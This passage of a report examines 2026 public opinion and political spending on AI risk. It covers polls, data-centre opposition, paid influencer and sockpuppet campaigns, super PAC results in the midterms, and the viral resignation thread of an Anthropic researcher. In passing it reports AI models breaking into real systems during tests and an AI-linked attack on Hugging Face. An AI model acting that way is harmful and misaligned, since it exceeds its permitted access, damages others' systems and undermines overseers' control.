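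The 6% is consistent with the high percentages of people who call AI policy important. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they were rating goals for AI policy and didn't have to choose between that and cheaper health care. Similarly, 69% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but people follow many stories that never affect their vote.

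Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, may affect votes more. They featured in several midterm races in 2026. The October poll found that 66% of adults opposed building more in the United States, and 72% opposed one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans. Voters can see and hear a data centre, and a council can refuse to permit it, so opposition to data centres is a poor measure of how many people accept arguments about extinction.

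Salience could also change quickly. In a discussion published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a leading issue. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared AI with abortion. Voters disliked the idea of ending *Roe v. Wade*, but polls showed little sign of how much this would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. The comparison is a reason for caution about the 6%, which dates from before the Hugging Face break-in.

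It is unclear whether the September rise lasted. Concern was still high in the October poll, but ABC and the *Post* did not repeat the Reuters/Ipsos or Quinnipiac questions, so their results can't show a rise or a fall since September. They did repeat their own question about which party Americans trust to handle AI. In April, about equal shares chose Democrats and Republicans. In October, Democrats led by 26% to 19%, though 49% trusted neither. A modest Democratic advantage on an issue that few people rank highly would probably not decide many votes. Reuters/Ipsos or Quinnipiac would have to repeat their September questions word for word, preferably with larger samples, to find out whether concern persisted through the election on 3 November.

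### Britain and other countries

British opinion seems to have moved in the same direction. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov reported growing worry in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Britons were already fairly wary. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reported on a nine-country survey, published just before the September debate, in which 46% of Britons and 50% of Americans thought AI already harmed society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than 40% were neutral or didn't know.

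Public First also put the Politico questions to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries on the same days. Across all six countries, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). An average of 12% thought it almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

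*Politico* found that political differences were more noticeable in the United States than in Europe and Canada, where supporters of different parties were similarly wary. This partly supports the idea that American politicians have divided opinion on AI, since people elsewhere heard many of the same warnings without the same cues from their own leaders. But countries differ in many other ways, and one round of polling can't show whether the gap between parties' supporters had changed.

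In another British poll, by Opinium, almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among those aged 18 to 34, the share was about a third. People are not very good at identifying the causes of their own behaviour, and some who had lost interest in a chatbot might cite the warnings because they seem a more respectable reason. Records of how often the same people used AI before and after September would be far better evidence.

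### Many causes in the same weeks

Even if the 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, the poll measured only the total change, which can't be divided among at least five possible causes. Between the August and September interviews, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax. Americans were also still learning about the Hugging Face break-in.

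The events also caused one another. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, credit Coxon's resignation with reviving the debate on AI risk, but they also point to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. *The Blaze* went further, saying the employees' warnings had prompted Amodei's essay. If so, the effect of the resignation includes some of the effect of the essay and of television coverage of either. Without the attack, fewer reporters might have taken an interest in a researcher's resignation.

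More frequent polling would help only a little. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Amodei's essay followed within a week. To detect a rise of 3 points and tell which event caused it, a pollster would need to survey about 4,100 people in the few days between the two events and another 4,100 afterwards. Even then, the second sample would include people who first heard of the resignation from coverage of the essay, so the effects would still be partly mixed. Politico's poll didn't begin until 13 September and had no earlier results for the same question, so it can't show how much any of these events changed opinion.

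Interviewing the same people repeatedly measures change more precisely than polling a new sample each time. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned a panel of about 1,300 Americans on AI in February and March 2026, and again from 16 June to 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It kept 93% of respondents between rounds. When people's answers are fairly stable, differences between individuals largely cancel out. If the correlation between people's first and second answers were 0.7, for instance, the margin of error on a change would fall from about 3.8 points to about 2. The second round ended within days of the break-in, so a third round could show who had changed their minds since.

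Even a panel of this kind would not identify the effect of a particular post or podcast. Comparing members who said they had seen Coxon's announcement with those who had not would not isolate its effect, because people who saw it on X were probably already following AI news and would have seen the other warnings too. A single podcast is also unlikely to move the national average enough for the panel to detect.

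## Paid creators, sponsored videos and funded journalism

Spending records and investigations can show which messages somebody paid to spread, though polls can't separate the effect of one message from another. In the United States, much of the money passes through two political networks: Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) found that Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network.

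The two networks have different legal structures. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors. Public First Action is a dark-money group, a non-profit that may spend on politics without naming its donors. When Public First Action gives money to super PACs, they list it as the donor, so the public learns where the money came from only if the original donor announces it, as Anthropic did. Leading the Future also has a dark-money offshoot, Build American AI.

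Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to such groups before the midterm elections. The centre, which wants stricter campaign-finance law, argues that this money drowns out the public. The total includes money given to both networks, although they spent some of it fighting each other.

### Influencers and a bought list of supporters

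Build American AI planned to spend millions on advertisements promoting federal regulation in place of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In May 2026, WIRED reported that the group was also financing a campaign by social media influencers. According to The Insider, a Russian outlet that summarised the report, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation in the first of the campaign's two phases. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, marked her post as an advertisement but named Build American AI only in a later version.

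In the second phase, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about China. The speaker in a sample script has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, and she worries that China could get her children's personal data and take American jobs. Agencies encouraged creators to deliver such lines while cooking or looking after children, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to turn their videos into political messages.

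WIRED's evidence came from an employee of one agency, SM4, and from creators who had received offers. This is good evidence that the agencies made the offers, though not every offer led to a video. OpenAI replied that it had no corporate ties to Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no money or other support. Palantir, a data-analysis company, also denied funding them. The denials do not cover individuals such as Brockman, who gave his own money to Leading the Future.

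Build American AI also claims a "grassroots" movement of more than 500,000 people. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google's and Meta's advertising data to estimate that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 by the start of March 2026 on ads asking for people's contact details. Each sign-up therefore cost $1.00 to $1.20 if they all came from those ads, or $2.00 to $2.40 if only half did.

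The advertisements received 10 to 12 million views, so 500,000 sign-ups would be one for every 20 to 24 views. That seems high for online advertising, and some names may have come from elsewhere. Someone who enters an email address to help America "beat China" may not have formed a view on AI regulation. One advertisement used the words "Congress must act now", which could easily attract people who want stricter rules than Build American AI does.

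Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware", but it could be useful even if few people on it ever do anything. Transformer compares it with Stand With Crypto, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Stand With Crypto graded politicians and arranged visits to the Capitol, and its membership figures made it harder for politicians and reporters to dismiss the idea of a "crypto voter".

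### Posts that hide their sponsor

Readers can discount an advertisement if they know it is one. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked Leading the Future to several sockpuppets, accounts whose operators pretend to be independent people. One X account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers. It posted generic jokes until October, then switched to AI around the time the group began campaigning publicly. It often quarrelled with "Jonathan Doomer", an account whose owner claimed to have quit his job to warn people about AI. Both accounts started posting about AI on the same day.

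The matching dates are suspicious but could be a coincidence, since many people started accounts about AI that year. Payment records or login data would be much stronger evidence. Tyler Johnston, one of the two authors, also runs the Midas Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. Both sides have been accused of hidden coordination, and some people have claimed that Jacob Coxon's resignation thread was coordinated.

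The Midas Project published a larger investigation in November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that companies or groups had likely paid over 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to promote articles about AI. It identified at least two dozen campaigns, each promoting a different web page, and attributed them to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that recruits right-wing influencers. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and only three took a cautious view of AI.

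The evidence comes from the links, which usually sent readers to an address at mycreator.studio and then on to the article. The first address contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, and many of the final addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. WIRED had also identified another domain used by Urban Legend in 2022, and links from that domain had gone through mycreator.studio too. According to terms in an archived copy of Urban Legend's software from 2023, the firm pays creators for the clicks or other actions their links produce.

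This is strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts, and fairly strong evidence that it paid for many of them. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links publicly invited others to become paid influencers through the firm. The links do not identify the client, though one post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. For other campaigns, Model Republic inferred the client from who wrote the articles or whose interests they served, so the articles about chip sales do not prove that Nvidia paid. A single client is unlikely to have bought all the campaigns, since some attacked OpenAI, whose president helps finance Build American AI's parent organisation. Urban Legend declined to comment.

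Some of the articles also seem to have been paid for. Trending Politics filed four of its five articles in these campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells editorial advertisements, published an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours. Neither site responded to Model Republic. A reader who followed an influencer's recommendation to one of these articles might have thought that two independent sources agreed.

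Model Republic connected several campaigns to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group that David Sacks endorsed, partly because the influencers promoted articles by one of its advisers. The group said at its launch in March 2026 that it had $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of spending in election filings or in Meta's and Google's advertising data. The group replied that reports of its spending and structure were accurate. Both could be true, because payments to influencers would not normally appear in those records. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* had earlier found pages the group had taken offline, in which it called worries about AI's safety, energy use and effect on jobs "hoaxes".

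### Election advertisements that do not mention AI

Much of the money went to election advertisements, many of which never mentioned AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded an advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs that Public First Action funds also supported or criticised Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach.

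The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 airing a pro-Gober ad before the March primary. The ad's closest reference to AI was a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China".

Such advertisements can win votes without changing what anyone thinks about AI. Their funders presumably want to elect politicians who will be grateful for the support, and to worry other politicians. Spending on these advertisements is therefore a poor measure of how much either side spends on arguments about AI risk.

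### Grants for videos and journalism

Donors worried about extinction began paying for videos long before the super PACs existed. In September 2025, Abramovitch gathered figures for several YouTube channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, written with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund.

| Channel | Estimated cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | Everything the channel said it had spent |
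| Robert Miles | $1 million | About ten years' work, including roughly $300,000 in grants |
| The Cognitive Revolution | $750,000 | Two years of a podcast that earned back $500,000 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | Production and a year of its creator's time |
| AI in Context | $126,000 | One video, including staff time |

The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy provided at least $2.8 million of Rational Animations' funding. The careers charity 80,000 Hours paid for the AI in Context video. Mox, a venue connected with Manifund, later announced a paid three-month fellowship for twenty video-makers. In its advertisement for the fellowship, Mox promised donors an "opportunity for attention arbitrage", with about two hours of viewers' time for each dollar.

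Grants like these also influence what the public hears. Unlike with a $5,000 script, the creator usually decides what to say and has often been saying it for years. But donors choose whom to support, so a hundred funded creators could all be sincere and still mislead viewers about how many people came to their view independently. To address this, creators on both sides should name their funders in the video, where viewers will see it.

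Philanthropists also pay for reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy has supported, places early-career journalists in newsrooms to cover AI. Critics object that a funder with a known view on extinction risk should not pay reporters who cover the subject. The centre says that donors have no say in the stories and that the newsrooms edit them. This answers the charge that donors dictate stories, but donors could still influence the agenda by increasing the number of reporters on one subject. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the outlet that investigated Build American AI. Transformer's figures on the sign-up advertisements came from public data, so readers can check them.

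Public First Action has drawn a similar complaint. Transformer pointed out that the group presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. In the group's defence, the safeguards it wants would also bind Anthropic. Accelerationists would answer that a company of that size can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small rival, so the donation could be both sincere and good for business.

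### The price of a viewer-minute

Abramovitch wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety videos as they compare health charities. He adjusted the time people spent watching each channel for quality, then divided it by the channel's cost. The formula for the adjusted time is:

**quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm**

YouTube shows each video's views and length. When creators did not provide their own data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video.

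He chose the other three factors by judgement. Qa is the quality of the audience. A randomly chosen person counts as 1, people with more influence or at a turning point in their careers count for more, and an audience of only the US president might count as a billion. Qf measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average Robert Miles video. A video has a Qf of one quarter if a donor would exchange four minutes of it for one minute of Miles. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the donor agrees with the message. If a donor most wants to recruit researchers and values a call for a pause half as much, a video calling for a pause would get 0.5. A video urging faster development might get −1.

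The adjustments make a large difference for Miles's channel. Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. He set Qa at 12 for Miles because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first, and a few people said his videos had helped lead them to a career in AI safety. If the other two factors are 1, the result rises to about 380 adjusted minutes per dollar.

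Abramovitch estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Promoting a video through YouTube advertising buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement buys about the same, or 24 if each American viewer counts as three average people. Without the adjustments, the channels would probably still produce more minutes per dollar, but by a smaller margin. On Miles's unadjusted figures, the advantage over YouTube advertising is about four to one.

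Build American AI's sign-up advertisements got 17 to 24 views per dollar. If each view lasted 15 seconds, as Abramovitch assumed for promoted videos, a dollar bought 4 to 6 minutes of viewing. A $5,000 TikTok video would need roughly 100,000 views to match the advertisements' price per view. Influencers may be worth more to an advertiser because their followers trust them, but nobody has published evidence that these videos changed anyone's mind.

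One creator disputed the numbers for his short videos. His result rose from 18 to 389 adjusted minutes per dollar when calculated with the viewing times and costs he said were correct. He also said that viewers watched an average of 12% of his most popular podcasts, about a third of the share Abramovitch had assumed, and that paid promotion had inflated some podcasts' view counts. Abramovitch accepted that the data contained mistakes. He defended his higher figure for the creator's costs, saying that he had counted unpaid time for everyone and that paid promotion was already counted as a cost.

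The disagreement about Dwarkesh Patel's podcast is harder to settle with better data. Chen wanted to include it because important people listen to it. Abramovitch left it out because few of its episodes concern AI safety and nobody in his informal survey had named it. If one listener who advises the president can count for as much as millions of others, the ranking depends on who listens, which YouTube does not publish.

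Manifund also had an interest in the answer, since it funds such videos and was considering funding more. Abramovitch invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and insert their own values, which makes his assumptions easy to challenge. But even perfect values would give only the cost of attention from a preferred audience, because the calculation counts an hour watched by someone who disagrees throughout the same as an hour watched by someone who changes careers.

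### Laboratories that own media

A company can also buy a channel outright. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a talk show that streams for three hours every weekday and often interviews technology executives (OpenAI, 2026). Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) put the reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*, TBPN took in $5 million from advertising in 2025 and said it was on course for $30 million in 2026.

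OpenAI promised that TBPN would stay editorially independent and keep choosing its own guests. Altman posted that he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Semafor that the purchase agreement includes a commitment to independence, and argued that the show would be more effective if people recognised it as independent.

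The promise has some value, but the structure of the deal gives reasons to doubt it. TBPN reports to Lehane, whose job is to promote OpenAI's interests with governments and the public. It is also closing its advertising business, so it will depend on OpenAI for money. Even if the hosts stay honest, they could hesitate to invite a former OpenAI employee with a damaging story. Comparing the show's guests and questions before and after the sale would be a good way to test this.

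The AI company xAI acquired a media company before OpenAI did, when it took over X in 2025. Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns xAI, so Musk controls both a frontier AI laboratory and the software that determines which posts about AI people see on X, including posts about his competitors. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also bought the podcast network Turpentine in 2025.

### The November 2026 midterms

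Both networks claimed success after the elections on 3 November. The figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report in NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

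Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the report appeared. Estimates of the spending differ, partly because Leading the Future also spent money on state elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cited a total of $79 million from AI super PACs in House and Senate races.

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but Leading the Future often supported candidates who were going to win anyway. If each of its 48 candidates had started with a 90% chance, about 43 would have won without its help. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards loyal politicians and improves a group's record. The side backed by crypto or AI super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had been called. Most of the money in those races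 came from the crypto industry, including more than $64 million in Ohio, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of AI spending.

The most expensive fight between the two networks was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Brockman later backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees.

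In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican congressman Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law.

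These two races are weak evidence of voters' views on AI regulation, because Democrats did well across the country and won control of Congress. Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. If the networks' money or their positions on AI had decided those races, Republicans backed by one network should have done noticeably better than those backed by the other. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly attributes the Democratic victories to anger about data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. That anger may well have won votes, but it had local causes that would have existed without either network.

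Researchers could estimate the effect of the advertisements by showing them in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes there with those elsewhere. Neither network has published such a test. A test of an advertisement that calls a candidate a MAGA warrior could only show whether that phrase wins votes.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that he will agree with his backers. The political network Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida. He ended up supporting the kind of state AI regulation that the network's funders wanted to prevent.

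## Laboratory employees on X and in open letters

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician with almost no followers on X, announced there that he had resigned from Anthropic. His post about AI risk drew more than 160 million views at a time when the two AI networks were spending millions on advertisements. He had spent about three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code.

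### The thread and its first week

In the first of seven posts, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the third, he claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. According to Coxon, many people at OpenAI continued because they had not taken in how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but they thought nobody else would act responsibly and so wanted to get there first.

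In his sixth post, Coxon suggested agreements between American laboratories to pace their work, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable, but he did not say who would enforce either. Despite these suggestions, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the risk.

Most of the exact times below come from amuseonx, a newsletter by the commentator Alexander Muse, who thinks an advocacy network promoted the thread. The time of the first post is the best established, because *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post with a matching time stamp. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), by a blogger who defends Coxon, also puts the newspaper story 18 minutes before the thread.

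| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September, 7:46 pm | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes an exclusive story on the resignation |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts the thread |
| By about 8:19 pm | Three AI policy advocates share it |
| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic endorses it |
| 9 September, morning | Senator Bernie Sanders cites Coxon in support of a bill, and Governor JB Pritzker responds 42 minutes later |
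| 9 September | Senator Ted Cruz discusses the thread on television |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay calling for a slowdown |
| 13 September | Amodei tells CNN he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees |

Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet. Paddo quotes slightly weaker wording, that no plan is "clearly on track". Hubinger also stressed that current models pose relatively little risk and that he was worried about future ones, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. His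 colleague Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior people tend to be more concerned.

Some of the support for Coxon was less independent than it looked. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described Joe Benton as an Anthropic researcher who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But Benton had left Anthropic in late August, and he and Coxon had once been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

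Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

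The heads of the laboratories mostly responded to Amodei's essay. Noahpinion reported in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, quickly agreed with it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, said he admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Amodei accepted much of Coxon's diagnosis but not his most drastic remedy, writing that pacing did not mean halting model training.

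### Why the view counts differ

Reported view counts for the thread range from nearly 76 million in International Business Times to 169 million or more in other outlets, because X's counter kept rising and reporters read it at different times. It stood at nearly 76 million within hours and 86 million the next morning, according to Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. amuseonx put it at more than 123 million after 24 hours, and paddo recorded 169 million on 13 September. An article from 15 September still showed 169 million, so the post had received almost three-quarters of its views in the first day and had nearly stopped spreading within a week.

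The number also applies only to the first post. That post mentions superintelligence and gambling with lives, but the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 comes two posts later, and people had to open the thread to read it. Several outlets still attributed the number to the "kill us all" warning. About one view in 214 led to a like.

Lichtenberg went further and wrote of "over 100 million accounts on X", but X counts impressions, so an account that sees a post several times is counted each time. If the average account saw the post four times, 169 million views would come from about 42 million accounts, some of them automated and many outside the United States.

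The view count is more useful for comparing posts. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post would still be far ahead after a generous allowance for changes in X's software and audience.

paddo attributes the difference to the replies. Earlier resignations met with silence from colleagues, whereas this time people still working at the laboratories agreed in public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold a view start to express it once they see others doing so. It is a good explanation of why so many employees spoke in the same week, but a less certain one of the post's reach. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon posted, and nobody has published the view count at that moment. If the post was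 already spreading at its later speed, his reply cannot have started it.

Lichtenberg suggests two other causes: anger about data centres had made the public readier to believe the worst of AI companies, and an early burst of attention may have attracted more attention. Economists call the second process an information cascade, in which people copy the many others endorsing a claim and give less weight to their own judgement. A cascade can begin almost by accident and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Noahpinion adds the Hugging Face attack and a recent mathematical breakthrough by AI, but is unsure why this resignation spread when similar ones had not. With only one such success to study, any of these explanations could be right.

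### Did the thread cause the political response?

The evidence is strongest for what politicians said that week. Sanders cited Coxon within 15 hours. Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said on the talk show *The View* that he had read the "whole tweet thread" and found it highly concerning. According to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, a Reuters report published by CNA, the reaction was broader than after earlier statements by laboratory employees and included lawmakers who seldom take part in the argument over AI. So many of them spoke on 9 and 10 September, often naming Coxon, that his announcement probably played a part.

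The thread does not seem to have prompted the bills they mentioned. Cruz was already working on legislation with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". According to amuseonx, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned. Representative Ted Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for his own bill, which would require developers to build in an off switch, suggesting that he was already persuaded.

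Cruz may not have learned anything new about the danger either. In the same broadcast he recalled that Musk had told him a year earlier, on Cruz's podcast, that AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity. The thread gave Cruz a reason to talk about AI on television, but he kept his old view of what to do about it. El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reported him as saying that he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, and that shutting down the American industry would let China take the lead.

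Other events added to the pressure. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, but he asked about the Hugging Face break-in, and several lawmakers had sent similar letters in the preceding weeks. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the same day. That week Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems for a fourth time during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. *The Wall Street Journal*'s story may also have mattered, since a senator's staff would trust a national newspaper more than an account with no history. But Coxon had given the interview in advance, so the story and the thread were two parts of one announcement, and it makes little sense to separate their effects.

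The break-in is the most serious rival explanation. Coxon called it a warning shot that had made agreements between laboratories more viable. But if the break-in had been enough by itself, the wave of statements should have come in July or August. An insider's warning does not seem to have been enough either, since Sharma's produced no such wave in February. Most plausibly, the break-in made the warning believable and Coxon gave politicians an occasion to respond. Reactions to the break-in story in Engagious' focus groups fit this explanation. But February and September also differed in other ways, including the growing opposition to data centres.

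Much less happened on measures that needed a majority vote. Solender reported that House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. The House had four working days left before the election and planned only one vote on the subject, on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of those who make them. This is the pattern Walgrave and Van Aelst found in older research, in which media influenced speeches much more easily than laws.

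The thread may have led Amodei to publish his essay sooner, but the idea of pacing did not come from it. He gave the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of self-improving AI as his reasons, and more than a thousand laboratory employees had already asked for pacing in July.

### The charge of an orchestrated campaign

Many accelerationists thought the episode was a lobbying operation. David Sacks laid out the timing on the *All-In* podcast, and Parker Thayer, an investigator at the conservative Capital Research Center, traced the first accounts to share the thread. Their argument is better than the cruder versions on X because it does not depend on Coxon lying about his beliefs.

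The argument is that somebody arranged the story, since a newspaper had it before the public did. An account with almost no followers then attracted three professional advocates within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which helped shape California's AI legislation; Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and leads the AI Futures Project. The 14th person to share it worked for Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

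Some of these people have financial links to Anthropic through its early investors. amuseonx reports that a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. A bill was ready when Coxon posted, and within days Anthropic's chief executive was proposing rules that a rich company could afford but a small competitor could not. Rules that require developers to monitor or withdraw their models would also exclude open models, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. On this account, the public thought it was hearing one person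 acting on conscience, when it was hearing an industry faction with a legislative programme.

Later reporting strengthened part of the case. On 24 September, Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. It cited two people familiar with the arrangement and an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. The firm has represented Yudkowsky. On the day of that email, Coxon answered "Not at all" when the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward.

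If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was misleading at best. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) argues this forcefully, and neither Coxon nor the firm answered the publication's questions. His statement to *The Washington Post* was narrower. He said he had not worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before posting it, according to the newspaper's report as quoted in Althouse's *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026). An email from the following day does not contradict that. RedState reports that he admitted gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but said he did so afterwards.

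The more damaging allegation is that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance to coincide with the announcement, which would mean the firm knew the announcement was coming. According to Pirate Wires' own summary, which the forum user SmokingJoe (2026) reposted in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, the allegation rests on one source.

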